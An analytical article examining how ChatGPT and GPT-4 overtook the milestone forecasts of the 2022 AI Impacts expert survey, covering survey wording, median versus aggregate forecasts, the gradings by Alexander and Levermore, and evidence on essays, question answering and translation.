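# Milestones in the 2022 AI Impacts survey overtaken by ChatGPT and GPT-4

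## What the survey asked and what researchers forecast

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sent the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI to machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2022. The broadest questions were about machines that outperform humans at everything, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance of such machines within 37 years. AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, or milestones. Some are physical, like folding laundry, some are games, and roughly a third involve reading and writing text or code.

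OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the survey closed. Reviewers soon judged that AI had met several milestones that the researchers had expected to take three to ten years. Whether that judgement is correct depends on the exact wording of the questions and on how people combined a small number of answers into a single forecast year.

### Who answered

Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the survey and accepted responses from 12 June to 3 August 2022, according to AI Impacts' own write-up, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). They began with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and randomly divided these researchers between themselves and another survey team. They contacted about 4,271 people and got 738 responses (17%), some of them partial. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler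 and colleagues, 2025), a journal article that covers this survey and a larger one from 2023, reports that 536 people finished.

That response rate is ordinary for a long list of busy specialists, but the sample could still be skewed. In the 2023 survey, people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If the 2022 sample was skewed the same way, it underrepresented the researchers most likely to have seen an unreleased language model.

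The 2022 survey largely repeated one from 2016, in which an overlapping team put nearly the same questions to authors from the same two conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 of them, 21% of those contacted. To keep the surveys comparable, AI Impacts reused all 32 milestones in 2022, whether or not AI had already achieved them, but it edited some of the background notes. For example, it kept the task of sorting long lists of numbers but changed the accompanying note. The 2016 note said that Neural Turing Machines, an early design for networks that learn simple algorithms, "have not been able to do this". In the 2022 questionnaire that AI Impacts published, the note refers to "the original" Neural Turing Machines and puts the failure in the past tense.

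A respondent in 2022 could be asked about a task they believed AI could already do. The form had no option for saying so, but respondents could enter zero years. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's 2023 essay on the two surveys for the magazine *Asterisk*, reports that a few did.

Nobody answered all 32 questions. In 2016 each researcher saw four tasks chosen at random, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and each task received few answers, such as 42 for the history essay and 36 for Python code. If the 738 people in the 2022 survey also saw four tasks each, there would be about 90 answers per task, split evenly between the two versions of the question.

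### "Feasible", and two ways of asking

AI Impacts asked when each task would be feasible, not when someone would build a product or bring it to market. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs "could implement it in less than ..." if it chose to. The instructions told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

This test is looser than it may look. Cost and adoption don't matter and, more importantly, a task becomes feasible before anyone demonstrates it. If a leading lab shows a working system nine months after a respondent fills in the form, the task was already feasible when the respondent answered, because a leading lab was able to implement it within a year. Outsiders can rarely confirm this until the system appears, so the date of a public demonstration is only the latest possible date for feasibility. The true date may be up to a year earlier, or earlier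 still if no lab had tried.

Respondents got one of two versions of the question, assigned at random, and kept the same version throughout the survey.

- **Fixed probabilities.** "How many years until you think the following AI tasks will be feasible", with three blanks to fill in: one for a small chance (10%), one for an even chance (50%) and one for a high chance (90%).
- **Fixed years.** "How likely do you think it is" that each task will be feasible within 10 years, within 20 and within 50? Here the three blanks take percentages.

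Suppose someone thinks AI has a 50% chance of writing a good history essay within ten years. They would write "10" in the middle blank of the first version and "50%" in the first blank of the second. Both answers give the same point on a curve showing the probability that the task is feasible by each future date. Each version collects three points on that curve.

In practice, the fixed-years version produced systematically later forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Alexander gives an example from 2016, the milestone on grouping images of unfamiliar objects. Researchers asked to name the year with a 50% chance answered about 2020, while those asked for the chance by 2026 answered 50%. The two groups differed only in the form of the question, but their dates for a 50% chance were about six years apart.

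### Median and aggregate forecasts

There are two common ways to boil the answers down to one year, and writers often mix them up.

The median forecast is the middle 50% answer, ordered from soonest to latest, among everyone who got the fixed-probabilities version. If the middle answer in summer 2022 was three years, the median forecast is 2025. It excludes people who got the fixed-years version.

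The aggregate forecast uses both versions. For each respondent, the researchers fit a smooth curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities. They use a gamma distribution, a standard two-parameter shape for waiting times that starts at zero and can trail off a long way to the right. If person $i$ attached probability $p_{ij}$ to year $t_{ij}$, for $j = 1, 2, 3$, the fitted cumulative curve $F_i$ is the one that minimises

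$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \left(F_i(t_{ij}) - p_{ij}\right)^2.$$

They then average the curves of all $n$ respondents:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

The aggregate forecast is the year in which $G$ reaches 50%.

The two methods can give different dates even when everyone answers the same version of the question. If two of three respondents give a 50% chance within three years and the third expects nothing for decades, the median is three years. The third person adds almost nothing to the averaged curve, so it reaches 50% only when the other two curves have each reached 75%, which could easily take several more years. Including the fixed-years answers, which give later dates, usually makes the aggregate date later still.

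Neither the median nor the aggregate is the definitive forecast. The median is easy to interpret, but it omits half the respondents and most of the answers from the other half. The aggregate includes everyone, but it relies on an assumed curve shape and combines two versions of the question that people demonstrably answer differently.

### Why the Python milestone has two dates

One milestone is writing Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, which sorts a list. The median forecast in 2022 was 2025. However, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the same researchers' forecast as "around 2027".

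The two figures are compatible because 2027 is the aggregate forecast and 2025 is the median forecast. 80,000 Hours evidently took its year from a chart in the journal article by Grace and colleagues, and it reproduces the chart with a caption calling the points "median estimates". According to the article's own caption, each point marks the year when the aggregate distribution reaches 50%. The later date is given as "around" 2027 because the article prints no number beside the Python point.

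The confusion between medians and aggregates goes back to the first survey. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues list a figure for each task in a column headed "median (years)", but they calculated those figures from the averaged curve, so they are aggregates. The figure for Python is 8.2 years, or 2024, while the plain median in 2016 was ten years, or 2026. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for Python moved one year earlier, while the aggregate forecast moved about three years later.

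Mixing aggregate forecasts with medians can create a false trend. The median forecast for AI writing high-school essays moved later, from 2023 in the 2017 paper to 2025 in the 2022 survey. But the 2017 paper's abstract gives the aggregate forecast, 2026, and comparing that with the 2022 median makes researchers seem to have grown slightly more optimistic.

### Ten milestones and their forecast years

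The table below gives only median forecasts, as Alexander tabulated them for both surveys. The wording is shortened from the 2022 questionnaire. A half-year means the median fell between two answers.

| Milestone | Key wording | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | An essay for a high-school class that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2023 | 2025 |
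| Simple Python code | "Concise, efficient, human-readable" code for algorithms like quicksort, given only a specification of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work | 2026 | 2025 |
| Translation | About as good as a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", across most popular languages and most kinds of text | 2023 | 2027 |
| Factoid questions | Beat a subject expert who has internet access at any "easily Googleable" factoid question, with answers found online | 2021 | 2026.5 |
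| Open-ended factual questions | The same bar for questions like "When does home insurance cover roof replacement?" | 2026 | 2027 |
| Questions without a definite answer | "Good answers in natural language" to questions like "Is the thylacine extinct?" | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explaining game moves | For any computer game a machine plays well, an account of its moves that "feels concise and complete to a layman" | 2026 | 2031 |
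| Sorting long lists | Learn to sort lists "much larger than in any training set used", without being given the form of the solution | 2021 | 2027 |
| Grouping unseen images | Sort pictures of new objects into classes after training on a dataset with "completely different classes" | 2020.5 | 2025 |
| Poker | "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2019 | 2027 |

Several of these milestones have conditions that their short labels omit. The essay must get past plagiarism detectors as well as satisfy a teacher. The Python system may start from only two kinds of information, and the sorting system must learn its method without being given it. Answers to factoid questions are compared with those of an expert using a search engine, a much higher standard than an ordinary person without one. The translation milestone, however, only requires the skill of a bilingual amateur.

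Between the surveys, the median forecast moved later for nine of the ten tasks, all except Python, and poker's moved by eight years. Some drift is natural when a forecast date passes without a clear success, and a shift of a year or two could be noise because each task got so few answers. Still, respondents in 2022 put sorting five years away and answering questions without a definite answer ten years away, just as respondents had in 2016.

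The medians also cluster at round numbers of years. Of the 32 milestones in the 2022 survey, 16 have a median of 2027, exactly five years out, and another six have 2032, exactly ten. These include tasks as different as assembling Lego, transcribing noisy speech and matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. Researchers are unlikely to have worked out the same date separately for each. They seem to have used "five years" to mean "fairly soon", so a median of 2027 is best read as a rough estimate.

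### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022, 119 days after the survey closed. It was built on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI had tuned this model with human feedback to follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023, and paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it immediately.

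ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released within a year of the survey opening. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", any milestone that either system met was therefore already feasible when the researchers responded, and the correct answer was zero years.

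## The case that the forecasts were overtaken within months

Alexander graded all 32 milestones in June 2023, using three judges. He dated each milestone that AI had met and compared the date with the median forecasts from both surveys. He counted nine milestones met in the comparison with the 2022 medians, all of them early. AI met eight of the nine before the year by which respondents had given it only a 10% chance of doing so.

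| Milestone | Year met, according to Alexander | Median wait in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | 5 years |
| Grouping unseen images | 2021 | 3 years |
| Simple Python code | 2021 | 3 years |
| Sorting long lists | 2022 | 5 years |
| Factoid questions | 2022 | 4.5 years |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 5 years |
| Questions without a definite answer | 2022 | 10 years |
| Explaining game moves | 2022 | 9 years |
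| History essay | 2023 | 3 years |

Three of these were met before the survey. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat human players at Texas hold 'em, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three judges agreed this met the poker milestone. Alexander dates image grouping and simple Python code to 2021. By his grading, the Python forecast was already out of date when the researchers made it, so ChatGPT did not overtake it. He marks translation as not yet done in June 2023, so it does not support his case either.

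The judges credited another five milestones to ChatGPT. Alexander doesn't name them, but he says the researchers had expected them to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. They are almost certainly the five tasks his table dates to 2022, which have forecasts of 5, 4.5, 5, 10 and 9 years, in that order.

He dates the remaining milestone, the history essay, to 2023 in his table, although he opens the piece by saying that AI started writing high-school essays "last year". Either date is well before the median forecast of 2025.

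### Problems with the grading

Alexander counted nine milestones as early and none as late, but none could have been late by June 2023. The soonest median in the 2022 survey was 2024, for beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, so anything AI had already done was early by definition. The number of milestones met is better evidence. If respondents had given every task a 10% chance of being feasible by June 2023, they would have expected about three of the 32 to be met. Alexander found nine. Without the three that predate the survey, he found six of 29, still about twice the expected number.

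He also treats two tasks inconsistently. In his table for the 2016 forecasts, he lists AI as having transcribed speech as well as a human in 2022 and reconstructed a filmed scene from a new angle in 2021, but in his table for the 2022 forecasts he marks both tasks as not done. Respondents in 2022 gave each a median of 2027, so counting them as done would raise the tally of early milestones from nine to eleven. Treating them as not done would weaken his verdict that the 2016 forecasts were "just right", because he bases it on six milestones coming early and six late, and these two are among the six early ones.

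Alexander calls the span between the 10% year and the 90% year a 90% confidence interval, but it is an 80% interval, with 10% of the probability on either side. The error doesn't affect his main point, because respondents gave less than a 10% chance to anything that happened before their 10% year. He also says ChatGPT was released three months after the survey, but it was almost four.

### What "feasible" does to the dates

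Alexander treats three months as the right answer for the ChatGPT tasks, but under the survey's definition the right answer was zero. The difference is tiny compared with forecasts of four to ten years, but it matters more for the question of who could have known it.

The survey in effect asked what the richest labs could already do, or nearly do, and few respondents could have seen those labs' unreleased models. That partly excuses their forecasts, but a good deal was public. In April 2022, two months before the survey opened, Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model that outperformed its predecessors mainly because it was trained with more computing power. On Metaculus, a website that scores people on their forecasts, the expected date for one version of general AI became much earlier that month. Most commenters attributed the change to PaLM, according to Alexander, and neither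 ChatGPT nor GPT-4 later moved the date much.

Some people drew strong conclusions from published work before the survey began, but they were forecasting something much broader than a history essay, and Alexander isn't impressed by their record. After OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier model, they cut about 20 years from their forecast date, then added 15 back for no clear reason before cutting again.

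The definition also makes it hard to show that a milestone has not been met. Angry Birds had the soonest median in 2022, and by June 2023 no AI had beaten the best human players. The task could still have been feasible, because perhaps no leading lab had tried very hard. Levermore (2023), who graded the 2016 forecasts for AI Impacts a few months before Alexander's essay, also points out that labs may keep results private. He therefore thinks his own count of met milestones is probably too low, and the same reasoning applies to Alexander's.

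### How the 2016 forecasts scored

The misses in 2022 are surprising because researchers had forecast the same tasks reasonably well in 2016. In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. From the 2016 respondents' 10%, 50% and 90% years, he estimated that they had expected about nine. His ten are the eleven in Alexander's 2016 table, minus the history essay.

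He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which measures how far probabilities fall from what happened. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the forecasters gave to milestone $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if AI met it and 0 if it didn't. Over $N$ milestones the score is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random gets about 0.33. The 2016 respondents got 0.21.

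February 2023 was six and a half years after the 2016 survey, but Levermore subtracted a year to allow for the word "feasible", because a lab could take that long to build a system for a feasible task. He looked up the probability that the median answers implied for each task within 5.5 years, rounding down to the nearest probability on the form. For Python, respondents gave a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, so he scored it as a 10% forecast. He judged that AI had met the milestone, which adds $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$ to the sum. Poker, at 90% within 5.5 years, adds 0.01. He acknowledges that the rounding is harsh on the respondents.

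Levermore then checked whether more cautious or more bullish forecasts would have scored better. The score would have been about 0.27 if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if the waits had been shorter by the same factor. This suggests that researchers in 2016 had the overall pace about right.

They were less good at telling the tasks apart. Someone who knew that AI would meet ten of the 32 milestones, but not which ten, could have given every task a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. Levermore takes a more positive view, partly because he reassigned the forecasts to tasks at random and got a much worse score of 0.31. But that was a single random draw, and the average over all possible shuffles of his rounded forecasts is about 0.27. So the respondents had some, but limited, skill at picking which tasks would come first.

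### The "customary distance" explanation

Alexander suspects that when researchers in both surveys were asked about a task that sounded hard but not hopeless, they picked a reasonable-sounding number of years, rather than forecasting a date, and would have picked the same number in any year. Suppose that number is six. Someone asked in 2016 says 2022, and someone asked in 2022 says 2028. If AI then manages the task in 2023, the first person looks prescient and the second foolish, although both followed the same rule. The idea comes from Platt's law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about 30 years away.

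He tests this by looking at how far the medians moved between the surveys. If researchers had a fixed date in mind, the medians should have stayed the same, and if they were only giving a customary number of years ahead, the medians should have moved six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two predictions. Grace and colleagues find a similar drift in 18 of the tasks, 15 of which had later forecasts in the newer surveys than in 2016. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so any such habit belongs to the field rather than to a few individuals.

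The three-year figure combines very different patterns. Twelve of the 32 medians slipped by five years or more, as we would expect if Alexander's explanation is right. Four of the five ChatGPT tasks are in this group. Another eight medians slipped by exactly one year, because the median wait for those tasks was ten years in 2016 and five years in 2022. Both numbers are suspiciously round, but respondents did think AI had come closer to doing these tasks.

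Five medians moved earlier, some by decades. The median for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition moved from 2051 to 2027, and the median for proving publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. Alexander says that respondents in both surveys put the hard-sounding tasks about 50 years away, but no median in his 2022 table is later than 2037. Researchers changed their minds a lot about mathematics, at least, and in the right direction. Grace and colleagues note that by July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

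A 2019 survey by a different team, of researchers from the same two conferences, provides a little more evidence that the forecasts weren't purely habit. Zhang (2022) reports in *Forecasting AI Progress* that forecasts for several near-term milestones had become shorter. Even so, the habit of placing milestones a customary number of years away probably explains part of the error in the 2022 forecasts, mostly for medium-hard tasks such as answering questions, the kind of task ChatGPT was suited to.

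Alexander's other evidence is the order in which AI completed the tasks. He finds a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between this order and the one respondents expected, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. This is weak evidence on its own. Half of the 2022 medians are tied at 2027, and 23 of the tasks had no completion date yet, so the correlation depends heavily on how one treats the ties and the missing dates.

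### What can be said for the respondents

One defence of the forecasts is that the tasks AI had already done looked like trick questions. Someone who sees poker on a list of future achievements might reasonably assume that the task is something harder than what Pluribus did. Alexander raises this defence himself and answers it with the five ChatGPT tasks. His judges concluded that no AI had done these when the survey closed, so respondents had no reason to suspect a trick, yet they still predicted waits of four to ten years. His answer seems right, but it also means that the case against the forecasts rests mainly on those five tasks and the history essay.

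Six tasks is a small number, and they are closely related. All except sorting involve writing good prose in reply to a prompt, and a single advance in language models made them possible at about the same time. A researcher who underestimated that advance would have been wrong about all of them. The six failures are therefore not independent, and they don't show that the forecasts for robots and video games were wrong by as much.

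The forecasts varied with the wording of the question, which is a good reason not to take any single year too seriously. In 2022, the aggregate forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060, but for machines that could take over every occupation it was 2164, even though the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Wording also affects the milestone forecasts, where fixed-years questions tend to produce later dates than fixed-probabilities questions.

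But this doesn't make the 2022 forecasts more accurate. Alexander used the medians from the fixed-probabilities question, and including answers to the fixed-years question would generally have made the misses larger. In a sample of ten milestones from 2016, Levermore found that the fixed-years question gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

Grace and colleagues write that there are signs that the experts they surveyed "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we asked". Besides the wording effects, they cite the wide spread of answers, which means that few respondents can be close to the truth. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess. But averaging only helps when errors cancel out, and on the language tasks most respondents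 erred in the same direction.

### Whether researchers changed their minds

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. Their aggregate forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Because fourteen months had passed since the 2022 survey, a date one year earlier meant a wait about two years shorter. AI Impacts reported that the expected wait for AI to write a best-selling novel fell by more than half, which put the date at around 2030. The forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier; between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by only one year.

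The shifts were smaller for most of the tasks Alexander had marked as done. Grace and colleagues compared the fixed-probabilities answers from the two surveys, using averages that exclude the most extreme responses. The wait for a 50% chance shortened by 1.24 years for the history essay and 2.52 years for Python, but neither change was statistically significant. After allowing for the fourteen months between surveys, the forecast date for Python moved a little over a year earlier, and the date for the essay hardly moved.

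For poker, sorting and image grouping, the wait shortened by about a year or less, so the forecast dates moved slightly later. Among the nine, only two changes were statistically significant. The wait fell by 2.25 years for open-ended factual questions and by five years for questions without a definite answer.

Shifts of about a year were too small to bring waits of three to five years down to zero, so in late 2023 many respondents evidently still thought that the essay, sorting and even poker milestones had not been met. Either they were still giving a customary number of years, or they read the milestones more strictly than Alexander's judges did.

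## Essays, questions and translation: were the milestones met as worded?

A stricter reading of the milestones than Alexander's is easy to defend. Several of the language milestones include a condition that a chatbot can fail while still looking impressive, and the people who graded them in early 2023 had little evidence beyond quick trials and news stories. Better evidence has appeared since, but most of it measures something slightly different from what AI Impacts asked.

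### High grades for a history essay

The essay milestone requires an AI to write an essay for a high-school history class that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. AI Impacts gave a sample question, "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?", but didn't define a high grade.

Levermore marked this milestone as not met in February 2023. He had found a high-school teacher who gave two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or less, and a university essay on social policy that barely passed with 53 even though someone had picked out ChatGPT's better paragraphs. He also argued that if ChatGPT had written a whole school essay that got high marks, someone would have said so publicly. That argument is weak, because ChatGPT was only about three months old and a student who gets an A for its work has good reason to keep quiet.

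One of his readers tried the survey's question on ChatGPT, telling it that it was the highest-scoring student in a history class and asking for its best 1,200 words on whaling. A friend of the reader who teaches history gave the essay 5 out of 9, a strong pass for British pupils aged 14 to 16 but not a high mark. This was one essay marked by one teacher, but a larger test in Education Next, a US education journal, had similar results. ChatGPT's unedited essays earned passing marks at every grade level and did best on the tasks for younger children. In the upper grades it was "a solid B or C student".

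A forum comment attributed to Alexander objected to the "not met" verdict because school essays seemed a central use for ChatGPT and for Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Popularity with students doesn't show that the essays got high marks, but the point about GPT-4 was good. Levermore later wrote that he thought GPT-4 met the criteria, but that he hadn't looked in depth. He didn't change his table because GPT-4 came out after his cut-off date, though he accepted that its abilities already seemed fully developed by February.

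GPT-4's exam results are some evidence that it met the essay milestone. According to OpenAI's technical report, it scored 5, the top score, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which American high-school students take for university credit, and 4 in world history. But those scores combine essays with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the two Advanced Placement English exams, where essays carry more weight, GPT-4 scored only 2.

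Studies that had people mark whole essays are closer to the survey's question. In *AI, write an essay for me* (2023), a large number of teachers used standard criteria to rate argumentative essays by students and by ChatGPT, and gave ChatGPT's higher ratings. Scoring higher than the students in the sample doesn't quite show that ChatGPT would get a high grade, however. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) used an absolute scale. Raters recruited from the GRE, a US exam for graduate school admission, scored 200 essays from each of several language models without being told that AI had written any. On the exam's scale of 0 to 6, average scores were between 4 ("competent") and 5 ("generally thoughtful, well-developed"), and models from 2024 generally did better than those from 2023.

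Neither study used history essays, which need accurate facts as well as a tidy argument, but graduate admissions is a higher standard than high school. The first ChatGPT probably fell short of "high grades" and GPT-4 probably reached them. They were released less than four months apart, so it makes little difference to the assessment of a three-year forecast which one is counted as meeting the milestone.

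### Two kinds of detector

The other half of the essay milestone depends on what "plagiarism detectors" means. A plagiarism detector compares an essay with a database of web pages, publications and earlier student work, and flags matching passages. Language models mostly write new sentences, so long matches are rare and a ChatGPT essay normally passes.

An AI-text detector estimates from a text's style whether a model wrote it, even if none of its sentences appear elsewhere. *AI, write an essay for me* found differences that such software could pick up. ChatGPT's essays had a more varied vocabulary than the students' and more nominalisations (nouns made from verbs, like "expansion"), but fewer words that link points or signal how sure the writer is.

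The survey's wording fits the first kind better. AI Impacts first asked the question in 2016, when schools used plagiarism software to catch copying, and the clause makes sense as a way to stop a system pasting in somebody else's essay. On this reading it adds almost no difficulty, and the milestone depends mainly on the grade.

If the clause covers AI-text detectors too, the answer depends on the detector and the date. In 2023 many essays would have gone undetected. OpenAI's own detector recognised only 26% of AI-written text in the company's tests, and OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Teachers weren't a reliable check either. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* describes an experiment in which high school teachers and students saw pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. Teachers picked out ChatGPT's about 70% of the time and students 62%, where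 guessing would give 50%. Confident participants did no better than the rest. The task was also easier than a teacher's real one, because participants knew that one essay in each pair came from ChatGPT.

But a model could satisfy the clause one year and fail it the next because someone released a better detector. If the clause requires getting past every AI-text detector every time, models might still not meet it in 2026. A milestone that can lapse is hard to forecast, which is another reason to prefer the narrower reading.

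### Better than an expert with a search engine

Two of the question-answering milestones have nearly identical wording. Both require a system, "having found the answers on the internet", to answer "any" easily Googleable question better than an expert on the topic who has internet access. One covers factoids, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain, and the other covers open-ended questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when you turn on the microwave. Alexander and Levermore each counted both as met.

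The first ChatGPT doesn't seem to fit that wording. It had no web search and answered from its training data, so it hadn't found its answers on the internet in the ordinary sense. It also made facts up, as OpenAI warned at its release, and stated them as confidently as true ones. Such a system can't be trusted to answer "any" question, even if we take "any" to mean nearly all.

The comparison with an expert causes a different problem, because AI Impacts didn't specify what "better" means. If it means more accurate, an AI has almost no room to beat the expert on a question that is easy to look up. A toxicologist with a search engine, for example, will name the poison in oleander correctly almost every time, and so will most other people. If "better" also means faster or more clearly put, ChatGPT was already ahead on many questions. Respondents could reasonably have assumed either meaning.

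It seems a stretch to say that ChatGPT found its answers online because its training text came largely from the web, since the question describes an expert looking things up. A better argument that the milestone was met relies on the definition of "feasible", which covers what a leading lab could build within a year, not just what ChatGPT could do. In December 2021 OpenAI had already described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering open-ended questions. Human judges preferred its answers 56% of the time over those of people using the same browser. Those people weren't experts on each topic, so WebGPT didn't meet the milestone either, but it is a stronger candidate than ChatGPT and predates the survey by six months.

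Chatbots now search the web routinely, so they meet the requirement to find answers online. But if we take "any" literally, they still don't meet the milestone, because one invented answer is enough to fail it.

The remaining question-answering milestone has much looser wording. It requires "good answers in natural language" to factual questions that have no definite correct answer, such as "What causes the demographic transition?" or "How safe is seeing a chiropractor?" There is no reference to an expert or the internet, and the word "any" doesn't appear. A few sensible paragraphs covering the main explanations and the uncertainty would be enough, and ChatGPT could write those the day it was released. The forecast for this milestone was the clearest miss of those ChatGPT overtook. Respondents expected the task to take ten years, about twice as long as the other two, even though the wording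 of those is far stricter.

### Explaining moves in a game

The milestone on games requires an explanation of a machine's moves that "feels concise and complete to a layman", for any computer game that a machine plays well. Levermore first judged it "not met". In the forum comment attributed to Alexander, the commenter disagreed and cited Meta's AI for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in words. The commenter had also played part of a chess game with ChatGPT, which explained all its moves until it started making impossible ones.

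On 3 March 2023 Levermore changed his verdict to "met", after two trials of his own. He played Scrabble with ChatGPT and thought it explained its moves well. He then asked it to imagine watching DeepMind's program Agent57 play ten seconds of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and it gave a clear summary of what Agent57 was doing in the imagined scene and why.

These trials don't show much. In chess and Scrabble, ChatGPT explained its own moves, but it made impossible moves and so did not play well. In the Atari trial, it described a game that never took place. Nobody gave it a strong program's actual moves and checked whether its explanation was right.

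The wording doesn't strictly require that check, because the explanation only has to *feel* complete to a layman, so a fluent but made-up one could pass. Levermore's verdict is therefore defensible if the question is read literally, but a respondent who assumed the explanation also had to be true was forecasting a much harder task.

### As good as an untrained bilingual

To meet the translation milestone, AI only has to match an untrained bilingual, but it must do this for most types of text and most popular languages. AI Impacts made clear that hard languages such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic count too.

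In a forum comment attributed to Alexander, the commenter counted the translation milestone as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore had judged it unmet, and in his reply he offered what he called "questionable anecdata". He had asked two bilingual friends with no training in translation, and a third who had taken a university module in it. All three thought they were better than AI at translating web pages. He added that *Le Monde* had native speakers edit the AI-assisted translations in its English edition, and that one organisation he knew of still paid bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese, with AI only assisting them. The commenter then accepted Levermore's verdicts but was least sure of this one, and Alexander marked translation as not done in his article.

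Neither side had measured anything. The friends at least match the survey's description, but they were judging their own work against a machine's. *Le Monde* needs better than amateur translation because it is publishing a newspaper.

The best measurements come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly contest with human judges. Its organisers have become more impressed by large language models. They subtitled the 2023 findings "LLMs are here but not quite there yet", and Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) subtitled *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "The LLM Era is Here ...".

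By 2025 the organisers were worried that their tests had become too easy, so they picked difficult passages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for news, fiction, social media posts, transcribed speech and other kinds of text. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translated passage, then scored it from 0 to 100. They scored translations from professional agencies the same way. The table shows the three difficult languages that AI Impacts named and three others, with GPT-4.1, a 2025 successor to GPT-4, for comparison.

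| Translation from English into | Professional translators | GPT-4.1 | Best machine system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 84.5 | 80.8 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 84.0 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| Russian | 70.5 | 76.2 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 83.7 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 68.0 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

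Professional translators finished in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had a human translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest system overall, matched or beat them in ten. GPT-4.1 outscored the translators in six of the 14 pairs where annotators scored both.

The Arabic result comes from a stricter test than the survey's question requires. WMT asked for the Egyptian dialect, while AI Impacts asked only for "Arabic". Systems tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic, the usual written form.

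Individual scores are less reliable than they look. A single annotator judged all the English–Czech translations. For English–Chinese, the correlation between annotators' scores was only 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A machine-translation researcher who rechecked the Serbian results found that annotators had overlooked non-existent words and marked correct passages as errors. After re-marking 40 documents, the researcher still put Gemini clearly ahead of the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues also caution that the agencies' translations aren't edited as carefully as published ones would be.

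Even so, paid professionals are a much higher standard than the survey's untrained bilingual. A system that ties with an agency on difficult text has almost certainly met the survey's standard, and one that loses narrowly, as Gemini did in Japanese, may well have met it too. The ten-point loss in Icelandic is harder to dismiss, but Icelandic isn't a popular language.

At first sight, humans did better in the 2026 contest. WMT (2026) encouraged its translators that year to start from machine output and left many language pairs without any human translation. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the scores and found that human translation from scratch came first among 44 entries. Human editing of machine output came eighth or second, depending on whether scores are averaged over passages or whole documents.

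But human translations existed for only six of the 16 pairs they studied, including Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where professionals had also won in 2025. The overall ranking therefore compares humans and machines across different sets of languages. Kanojia and colleagues also entered translations they had selected from the output of seven models, which makes a rough correction possible. On passages that both had translated, humans working from scratch beat this entry by 5.7 points. The six strongest machine systems beat it by 5.9. The two comparisons cover different languages, so they don't prove a tie, but they suggest that the best systems and the human translators were close.

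The type of text matters more. The same entry was 14 points behind the humans on spoken material and less than four behind on everything else, with no detectable difference on software text. The gap on speech is partly because systems work from automatic transcripts that contain mistakes, while the judges compare the translation with the original video. The survey asked about "most types of text", which could reasonably leave out garbled transcripts.

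On this evidence, AI had met the translation milestone by 2025 at the latest, two years before the median forecast, and may have met it much earlier. None of these contests included an untrained bilingual, so they can't show whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 was already as good as Levermore's friends.

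## Python and sorting: does training on existing code count?

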